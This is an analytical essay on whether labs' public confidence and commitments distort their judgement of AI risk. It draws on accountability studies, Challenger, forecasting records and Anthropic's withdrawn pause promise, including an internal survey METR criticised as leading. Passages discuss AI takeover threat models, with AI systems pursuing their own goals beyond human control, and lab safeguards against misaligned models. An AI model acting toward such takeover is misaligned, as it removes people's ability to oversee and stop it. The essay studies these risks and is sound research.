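In a larger test, *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) asked participants whether to finish developing a product after a competitor had launched a better one. Some knew that another person would see their choice and could then decide how much money to entrust to them. Among 1,589 people, being observed had no detectable effect on the choice, but the estimate was imprecise. Observation could have raised the odds of choosing to finish the product by up to about 30%, or lowered them by about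 15%.

The same researchers found that observers do reward persistence. People who read about a chief executive finishing the inferior product rated that executive as having more integrity than one who abandoned it. In a game with real money, observers entrusted 60% of their funds to a person who had persisted and 47% to one who had stopped. Dorison and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may have learned this so well that they persist even when nobody is watching.

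That would explain the null result, but so might the experiment's design. The audience saw whether participants continued, but nobody had publicly promised the product beforehand. Strangers in an online game could therefore quit without contradicting their own statements, unlike a lab that cancels a model after promoting it for a year. So the best experiment on publicity doesn't quite test the kind that matters here.

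### Justifying a view before and after forming it

Having to justify yourself isn't always harmful. It depends partly on whether you already have a position to defend.

Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected their answers to stay confidential. Others expected to explain their views to another participant, whose own views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half the participants listed their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a scale, and the other half marked their position first.

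The researchers then scored the thoughts for complexity. Someone who wrote only that execution is barbaric got a low score. Someone who weighed the victims' view against the criminals', and said when each should prevail, got a higher one. The results supported three predictions:

- People who knew the audience's views, and hadn't yet committed themselves, moved their stated position towards the audience's.
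- People who didn't know the audience's views, and hadn't committed themselves, thought in more complex ways and anticipated objections.
- People who had already taken a position mostly produced thoughts that justified it.

Complex thinking isn't necessarily accurate, and views on capital punishment can't be checked against a correct answer. Other experiments come closer to measuring accuracy. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987), participants saw how real people had answered 16 items from a personality test and predicted their answers to another 16. Participants who expected to justify their predictions were less overconfident. In another of Tetlock's experiments, which used evidence from a murder trial, accountability made people less likely to force the evidence into a theory they already held. As Psych Safety's *Accountability*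 notes, this worked only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would be accountable.

Lerner and Tetlock brought this research together in a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn, before forming any opinion, that they will answer to an audience with the following features:

- Its views are unknown.
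- It wants an accurate answer.
- It cares more about how people reach a judgement than about which outcome they reach.
- It is reasonably well informed.
- It has a legitimate reason to ask.

In a later chapter, *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, Lerner and Tetlock (2003) stressed that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

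Most of a lab's audiences don't meet the conditions on this list. Investors have obvious hopes and care a great deal about the outcome. An executive who tells them in spring that the autumn model will be safe already has a position to defend when the tests are run. An outside evaluator such as METR comes closer to meeting the conditions, provided that staff know about the review before they run the tests. Even then, staff can guess that METR worries about risk and may write what they think it wants to read.

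### The space shuttle Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the 25th shuttle flight, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* as an appendix to its 1986 report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management.

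If each flight has the same independent risk p, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵. With the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, that chance is about 22%. With management's estimate of 1 in 100,000, it is 0.025%. At management's rate, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in about 270 years of daily launches.

A single accident is therefore strong evidence for the engineers' figure over management's. A loss somewhere in the first 25 flights is nearly 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. Someone who had been 99% sure that management was right should then have become about 90% sure that the engineers were. The 24 safe flights beforehand had given NASA little evidence about which figure was right, because even at a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 flights without a loss is 79%. The shuttle programme eventually lost two vehicles in 135 flights, or about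 1 in 68.

There were also warnings in the record of earlier rockets. Feynman reported that a range safety officer, who handles the danger from stray rockets, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. The officer thought that special care might bring this below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle had to be much more reliable because it carried people, but this was not evidence that it was more reliable.

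Feynman offered two explanations for the gap between NASA managers' and engineers' estimates of the shuttle's reliability, and didn't choose between them. Managers may have exaggerated to reassure the government and keep NASA's funding. Or they may have sincerely believed their estimate, in which case they were astonishingly out of touch with their own engineers. He wrote that NASA exaggerated the shuttle's reliability whether "for internal or external consumption", which leaves open whether the need to sound confident in public caused the gap.

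Events on the night before the launch show that optimism, whatever its source, did affect the decision. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, recommended against launching in the cold because they feared that rubber seals in the boosters would fail. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The commission concluded that they had done so to accommodate a major customer. That explanation doesn't depend on a public commitment, because a supplier can give way to a customer in private, even on a project unknown to the public.

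NASA's public promises may have affected the shuttle programme more through its launch schedule. The agency had presented the shuttle as a routine, economical way into space and was aiming for 24 flights a year. The commission found that this pace strained the programme. But the target also brought in money and customers, so it's hard to say how much of the strain came from announcing it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage to the seals as normal, because flight after flight came back safely. On this account, the error developed within the technical work, and the engineers took part in it. Timing may also partly explain the contrast between honest engineers and deluded managers, because Feynman questioned some of the engineers after the accident, when a failure was easy to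 imagine.

The record shows that the risk estimates differed hugely and that the decision followed the optimists, but not that publicity caused either. To establish that, historians would need to know what managers thought the risk was before NASA began promising a reliable shuttle.

### Organizations that keep talk and action apart

All of this assumes that an organization's statements have some connection to what it does. Sociologists have long argued that the two are often unconnected.

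John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the best-known version in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organizations adopt the policies, job titles and procedures that outsiders expect, because looking proper brings money and legitimacy. Following all these rules strictly would interfere with the work, and the rules may contradict one another, so organizations "decouple" them from daily activity. They discourage close inspection, and everyone assumes in good faith that colleagues are doing their jobs. Schools, for instance, check carefully that teachers have the right certificates but seldom check what happens in the classroom.

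In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the organization theorist Nils Brunsson argued that organizations can't satisfy all the demands they face, so they respond to some with talk, others with formal decisions and others with action. A strong statement can reduce the pressure to act, so an organization may even do the opposite of what it says. For example, a city council might find it easier to approve a motorway just after publicly committing to clean air.

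Meyer and Rowan's paper is a theoretical argument and Brunsson relied largely on case studies, so neither measured how often organizations behave this way. James Westphal and Edward Zajac provided some statistical evidence in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), a study of large American companies that had announced to investors that they planned to buy back their own shares. Many didn't follow through, even with money at stake, and this was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board.

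But decoupling doesn't necessarily last. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett described an elementary school where a new principal began enforcing rules that teachers had long treated as a formality, which greatly distressed them. Something similar could happen at a lab that hires safety researchers partly to make a promise look credible, if those researchers then take the promise literally.

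The theory also fits Challenger imperfectly. If NASA's low risk estimate had been purely for show, its managers would have relied on the engineers' judgement when deciding whether to launch. Instead, they pressed for a launch that the engineers opposed. Either they believed something close to the official estimate, or they were willing to run a risk they knew was much larger.

### What each view predicts for a lab

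The research on commitment and the research on decoupling suggest different behaviour once a lab has made a confident public claim.

| Situation | If public commitments bind | If talk and action are separate |
|---|---|---|
| A model the lab has promoted does badly on a safety test | The lab is slower to delay it than if it had promised nothing | The lab is just as ready to delay it, and finds a new way to describe the delay |
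| A safeguard the lab has promised becomes expensive | The lab keeps the safeguard for longer than it otherwise would | The lab keeps the wording and lets the practice lapse |
| Executives become more certain in public | Private estimates shift, or people override them | Private estimates and decisions stay the same |
| The speaker also makes the decision | The effect is larger | It makes little difference |

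Tetlock's work also implies that a lab that makes a claim about a model before testing it should be worse at interpreting the results than a lab that makes the same claim afterwards. A lab that announces in advance how it will judge the tests, without predicting the results, should do better than either.

Both views could be right about different statements by the same lab. Decoupling seems more likely for a vague claim that the communications team wrote, such as a promise to develop AI responsibly, because almost any decision is compatible with it. Commitment seems more likely when a named executive promises something specific, such as a release date or a particular safeguard, since outsiders will notice if it doesn't happen.

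A broken promise is also ambiguous, because a lab that abandons a safeguard may never have meant to keep it, or may have meant to and later decided it was a mistake. Records of the internal argument are better evidence than the outcome. The promise probably had some force if people cited it when they argued about what to do, even if they lost, and probably had none if nobody brought it up.

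## Are the people who sound most certain about AI the best forecasters?

In politics, the experts who sound most certain tend to forecast worse than their more doubtful colleagues. This pattern holds only partly in AI. Lab leaders have made several bold forecasts that did not come true by the predicted date, but most careful forecasters were further off because they expected AI to improve far more slowly than it did.

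### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasting, following 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years. He had analysed more than 82,000 predictions by the time the study ended in 2003, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*.

Tetlock asked experts for probabilities so he could compare them with what happened. David Epstein recounts some of the results in *Range* (2019). Events that the experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they had called sure things did not happen.

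Knowing a subject well did little to improve forecasts. Experts did about as well as professionals forecasting outside their own field, and better than undergraduates, according to a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that simple rules that projected the recent past forward beat the experts.

Good forecasters differed from bad ones in how they thought. Tetlock called people who explain everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and people who combine many smaller ideas foxes. Foxes were better calibrated and better at giving higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't.

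Foxes also learned more from surprises. Tetlock calculated how far each expert should have moved after an unexpected result, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Collins reports in *Expert Political judgment* that foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. If a result should have cut an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have dropped to 62% and a typical hedgehog to 74%.

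Overconfidence also rose with media prominence. Years of arguing on television may have made the experts surer of themselves, which would be self-persuasion. But producers may simply have invited people who already sounded sure. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants attention. He also recalled that the best political experts had given Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 election, while the most overconfident went as high as 95% or 98%. Clinton's defeat gave the first group a Brier score of 0.49 on that question and the second group at least 0.90. (One election is weak evidence about anybody's calibration, of course.)

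### Which kind of overconfidence matters for safety

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, separated three errors that researchers had been calling by one name.

- **Overestimation** is thinking you performed better than you did. A lab overestimates itself if it thinks its safeguards stop 99% of attacks when they stop 90%.
- **Overplacement** is wrongly ranking yourself above other people. A lab might believe it is more careful than its rivals when it isn't.
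- **Overprecision** is being too sure that your answer is right. A lab might correctly guess that its safeguards stop about 90% of attacks, but be far too sure that the true figure is within a point of that.

On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance and yet believe they did worse than others. A lab could therefore rank itself modestly among its competitors and still trust its safeguards too much.

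Overprecision is the most persistent of these errors. Soll, Palley and colleagues point out in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the truth, it does so as little as half the time.

Giving too narrow a range is also the error that matters most for safety judgements, because they often depend on the chance of an unlikely outcome rather than on the best guess. Suppose a lab estimates that a model would score about 50 on a test of dangerous abilities if a skilled attacker got the most out of it. The lab is 90% sure that the true figure is between 40 and 60, and its capability threshold is 65. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve, it will estimate a 0.7% chance that the model is over the threshold. But if the true figure has only a 50% chance of being between 40 and 60, the chance of being over the threshold is about 16%, even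 though the best guess is still 50. This error is much bigger than the self-persuasion found among debaters, which would turn an honest estimate of 8% into 7%.

Overplacement affects a different decision, whether to release a model. A lab that believes it is the most careful developer will see more benefit in staying ahead, and so more reason to release it.

### Why audiences listen to confident people

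Listeners tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) tested how students judged two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and the last two also showed that confidence affected how knowledgeable an adviser seemed.

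This preference can reverse once errors come to light. In mock-trial experiments, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) found that a mistake damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it, and that after an error a hesitant witness could be more believable than a confident one.

But the penalty that Tenney and colleagues found depends on the audience learning of the error. A lab's launch claims attract customers within days, while good evidence about how a model behaves in use can take months to accumulate, and by then the lab may be promoting its next model. Claims about a catastrophe take even longer to check. Labs that deserve the penalty may therefore seldom face it.

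Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation left little doubt. A lab that sounds completely certain may therefore lose some of the readers it most needs to convince, such as a regulator's technical staff.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

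A speaker can usually give a numerical range without losing much trust. Vague admissions of doubt cost more.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 people. Participants preferred confident advisers to ones who said they were "not sure", but they didn't dislike advice given as a range or a numerical probability. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. However, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably". These results mostly support Galef's view that a speaker can have an assured manner and still state honest odds.

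The same researchers then tested whether people act on uncertain advice. In Gaertig and Simmons (2023), *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, 17,615 people made predictions, mostly about sports, and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser. For example, some saw only a prediction that two football teams would score 45 points in total, while others were also told that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and could follow or ignore the advice. In 11 of the 12 studies, they followed it more often when it came with a range, although not all of these differences were statistically significant.

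van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, measured trust directly. In one experiment, people read that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, while others read only that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. The table combines four experiments of this kind and compares each group with people who read no mention of uncertainty.

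| Effect, in standard deviations | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The researchers also randomly varied which version of a live BBC News article on unemployment readers saw. Among the 1,531 readers who took part, adding a range to the figure had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians behind it.

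None of this fully applies to a lab talking about its own products. Official statisticians have little to gain from a particular unemployment figure, and most of the advisers in the 2023 studies were statistical models. More importantly, the best guess stayed the same whether or not people saw a range. When Schwardmann and van der Weele found that inflated confidence made people more convincing, those people were stating the probability that they had done well, so a lower number also reflected badly on them. A lab that reports an 8% chance of serious harm is in a similar position. It can probably add "somewhere between 3% and 20%" with little downside, but the 8% itself may drive customers away.

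### What careful forecasters expected from AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters", who had outstanding records in earlier competitions. Three years later, the organizers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the progress AI actually made.

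| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no forecast gives the superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts 0.58, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But the four errors aren't independent, because they all stem from the same unexpected surge in language models.

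Giving an event a 2.3% chance means being 97.7% sure that it won't happen, and in this case it did. Forecasters can be overprecise without sounding strident, so people who look for forceful language will miss overprecision in a modest-looking number.

The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. Tetlock had found that political forecasters expect too much change, and a forecaster who applied that lesson to AI would have been likely to underestimate its progress.

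The same institute now surveys a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. AI reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

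In spring 2026, after many earlier surprises, the panel still underestimated the pace of AI progress. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

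The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey question about when AI would solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward each. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI released what seems to be a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters on the public site Metaculus had expected a proof in the 2040s as of July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz adds that many of them don't update their entries often, so their real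 expectations were probably somewhat earlier.

Murphy and colleagues' panel did better on a looser question. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, which gives a Brier score of 0.16. A quarter of the panel put the chance below 30%, for a score of more than 0.49.

Some forecasts were good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with results at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, forecasters expected 62% and AI scored 82%. Looking only a year ahead evidently helps, though the clear misses were again too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They underestimated what AI could do much more than they underestimated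 how quickly it would change the economy.

Todd blames much of the error, including his own, on a change in the trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters couldn't tell whether that would last. He often assumed a pace between the old one and the new one, but the faster pace continued.

### Lab leaders and sceptics under the same rule

Public forecasts are harder to score than survey answers because speakers choose their own wording. To be scored fairly, a forecast should at least name an observable event and a deadline. It is right if it correctly said whether the event would happen by then.

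| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, March 2025: AI will be writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, founder of the lab xAI, 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, 2025: the largest AI company will have annualized revenue of $38 billion | September 2026 | Right, and too low |
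| Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, 2025: no single system will solve more than four of a list of hard tasks | End of 2025 | Right |

Amodei's forecast fails even on a generous reading. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read it as being about Anthropic's own code, and concluded that the company still hadn't reached 90% seven months after the prediction. The judgement on Marcus comes from *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts. The revenue comparison comes from Todd, who puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion in September 2026.

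Marcus was worse at forecasting AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict AI's leap in the subject, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

A handful of famous forecasts can't give a reliable success rate for either camp. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled only five forecasts by September 2026 and marked four wrong, but the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions. People remember a forecast because it was outrageous or because it came true, and both kinds of selection distort the record.

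Pass-or-fail scoring also treats a forecast that came true six months late the same as one that was off by decades. Todd suggests that someone who heard a lab leader say "six months" and took it to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. By that standard, lab leaders were much closer than the researchers who answered 2054. Todd isn't neutral, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also scores his own forecasts and finds them too slow.

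The people who sounded most certain about AI were often right about the direction of progress but wrong about its timing. Anyone planning for the next decade should have listened to them, but someone deciding which safeguards to have ready by September needed accurate dates.

### What does "high risk" mean?

Much public argument about AI can't be proved wrong. For example, Sam Altman wrote that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger counts this forecast as wrong, though no outcome could have disproved it.

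Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is a more serious example. He opened a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and called this his most important point. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than an individual could stop the US military.

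Christiano found it hard to say how high the risk of an AI takeover is. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and that he hoped government action would make it less likely. According to the subtitle, a top researcher says AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano did say that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but about the takeover itself he said only that it was reasonably likely that many people would die.

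A week later, Christiano told an interviewer that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) shortened this to "about 10%". Taken literally, the remark covers any risk closer to 10% than to 1%, which means anything above about 3% if closeness is measured by ratio.

These figures can be consistent. If the risk is 10% in the first year and 50% over three years, the risk in each of the next two years has to be about 25%. Christiano did say that much of the danger would come later. But the 50% figure assumed development at full speed, and in that case he put even the first-year risk at significantly more than 10%. A listener who heard only "high risk" could reasonably have inferred almost any number.

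Van der Bles and colleagues note that people vary considerably in how they interpret words such as "likely". In a classic example from 1951, the office of Sherman Kent, an American intelligence official, warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent's colleagues had agreed on the phrase without noticing that they understood it differently. When he later asked them what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

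"High risk" is even vaguer because its meaning depends on what is at stake. Most people would call a 5% chance of rain low and a 5% chance of dying in an operation high. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% could both sincerely agree with Christiano's sentence.

Stating a probability would help, but only somewhat. If three years pass without a takeover, someone who said 5% will have a much better Brier score than someone who said 50%. But this would be weak evidence about who was right, because three years without a takeover are less than twice as probable on the first view as on the second (95% against 50%). If governments slow development down, the condition for the 50% forecast won't have been met and nobody will be able to score it, and if there is a takeover, few people would probably be checking forecasts afterward.

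Christiano has made forecasts that are easier to score because they give probabilities. In February 2022, he gave AI about an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for far more drastic warnings about AI, had said at least 16%. AI did reach that standard. Both estimates were too low, but Yudkowsky's was better, with a Brier score of 0.71 to Christiano's 0.85 (lower is better).

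Questions about catastrophe can be made more precise too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a disaster killing more than 10% of the world's population. That threshold defines what would count more clearly than the word "takeover" does.

Numerical forecasts can also be ambiguous. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A critic pointed out in a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post, whose title begins *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, that the survey had asked what share of panellists would choose that description in 2030. An expert who was sure that 23% of panellists would choose it would give the same answer as one who thought there was a 23% chance that all of them would.

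### From public forecasts to private probabilities

A failed public forecast is poor evidence of what the speaker privately thought. Amodei may have fully expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025, or he may have given it a 30% chance and said it anyway so that people would prepare. Outsiders can't tell which is true, and Anthropic would have been planning around a mistake only in the first case.

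When Murphy and colleagues ran their first surveys, leaders of the top AI companies were predicting human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy experts. If the leaders' certainty had spread through the industry, the industry professionals should have expected faster progress than the other groups. This counts only somewhat against carry-over, because the industry group wasn't limited to people at the leading labs and may not have included anyone who decides what those labs release.

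Todd's record shows how far a person's public argument can differ from their private probability estimates. Critics accused him of repeating company hype in his March 2025 article. But when he had to give probabilities, he put the chance of AI's breakthrough in mathematics by the end of 2027 at only 7%, and he turned out to be too cautious.

Carry-over might even have helped the labs here. Lab leaders' public optimism about the speed of progress was more accurate than most experts' careful estimates, so a lab that planned around its own publicity would have been better prepared than one that trusted the superforecasters.

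A good record of forecasting AI capabilities is not a reason to trust someone's forecasts of danger. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relationship to how likely they thought a global catastrophe was. Someone who correctly predicted the Olympiad gold medal has earned some trust about what next year's models will be able to do, but not about whether they will be safe to release. Release decisions depend heavily on judgements about safety, and lab leaders have hardly any public record of those judgements to score.

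## Did Anthropic's promise to pause distort its judgement of risk?

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had. The employee who led the effort to drop the promise says the promise put heavy pressure on the company to find that its models weren't dangerous. The public record makes this believable, but no known decision was clearly wrong because of that pressure. Even after dropping the promise, Anthropic published at least one finding that sounded more certain than its private version.

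### How the promise worked

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, it would stop training or deploying the model until they were. The strictest safeguards were part of numbered AI Safety Level (ASL) standards.

Four thresholds matter most here. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.)

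| Threshold in 2025 | What the model could do | What Anthropic would need |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Help novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate entry-level AI research | A written case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | Protection against state-backed attackers |
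| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | Protection against state-backed attackers |

Anthropic never described the safeguards for CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 in much detail, so the table gives what people generally took the policy to imply.

Anthropic kept the right to revise the policy, and warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It used that right early. In its log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls from the first year. The company finished one round of tests three days late, so it extended the interval from three months to six. It also designed some tests without the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed little risk and made the rules more flexible.

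### How firmly Anthropic stated it

Few readers of Anthropic's public summaries would have guessed that the promise was so easy to change. When Anthropic announced version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment" to the same effect. Neither statement makes an exception for what competitors do.

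Employees apparently went further in private. One critic of the company recalled staff saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. The subject came up because the critic thought Anthropic had already broken a vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Staff disputed that Anthropic had made any such promise, and pointed to the policy as the explicit commitment to hold the company to.

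That is one person's memory of private conversations. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy rewrite, agreed that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and said that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. When Anthropic replaced the old policy on 24 February 2026, he published a long personal explanation.

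Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 threshold within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers by then, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so much that the effect would be the same. He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause alone, because some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

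Declaring either threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company, with little public benefit that Karnofsky could see. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough. But he said he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

The release rule from earlier shows how a penalty like this could affect a finding. Suppose that missing a real crossing would cause 20 units of harm, which declaring it would prevent. If a declaration only obliges the company to write a report, a burden of 1 unit, the company should declare a crossing once the probability is above 5%. If a declaration triggers a long pause, a burden of 10 units, the cut-off rises to 50%. A team could then believe there was a 30% chance that the model had crossed the line and still announce that it hadn't.

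On those numbers, carrying on at 30% is the right choice. But Anthropic couldn't openly carry on without rewriting the policy or invoking its exception for competitors. It was easier to announce that the model was below the threshold, which outsiders would take as reassurance about the danger.

Karnofsky is an interested party. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, and a story about perverse incentives helps justify it. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and one critic complained that people were debating the change without mentioning the money at stake for him and the company's leaders. By saying that nobody made unreasonable calls, he also defends Anthropic's past decisions. But he was well placed to notice the pressure, and admitting to it gives outsiders a reason to doubt findings that Anthropic had presented as careful.

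### Caution when the safeguards were ready

If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should have been cautious when stronger safeguards were within reach, and reluctant to find danger when they weren't.

Anthropic was cautious in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections without proof that its models posed a high risk of helping people build weapons. It did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

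A lab that was distorting its risk estimates to avoid trouble would have waited. But this decision didn't require a pause, so it can't show how Anthropic would have behaved if a pause had been required.

Anthropic also narrowed the security standard that month. Under version 2.2, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Previously, the standard had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Anthropic described the change as minor. Karnofsky said some people had thought the standard required protection against technically sophisticated employees with authorized access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available.

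So a company can estimate risk honestly and still escape its promise by weakening what it promised to do. That change is at least visible in the published text, unlike a skewed risk estimate.

### The survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 capability threshold. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

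The main evidence was the internal survey of 16 staff mentioned earlier. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives details of how Anthropic ran it. The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR found several problems:

- Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out.
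- The label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".
- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".
- Five of the 16 initially chose something else. Anthropic followed up with those five by direct message, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

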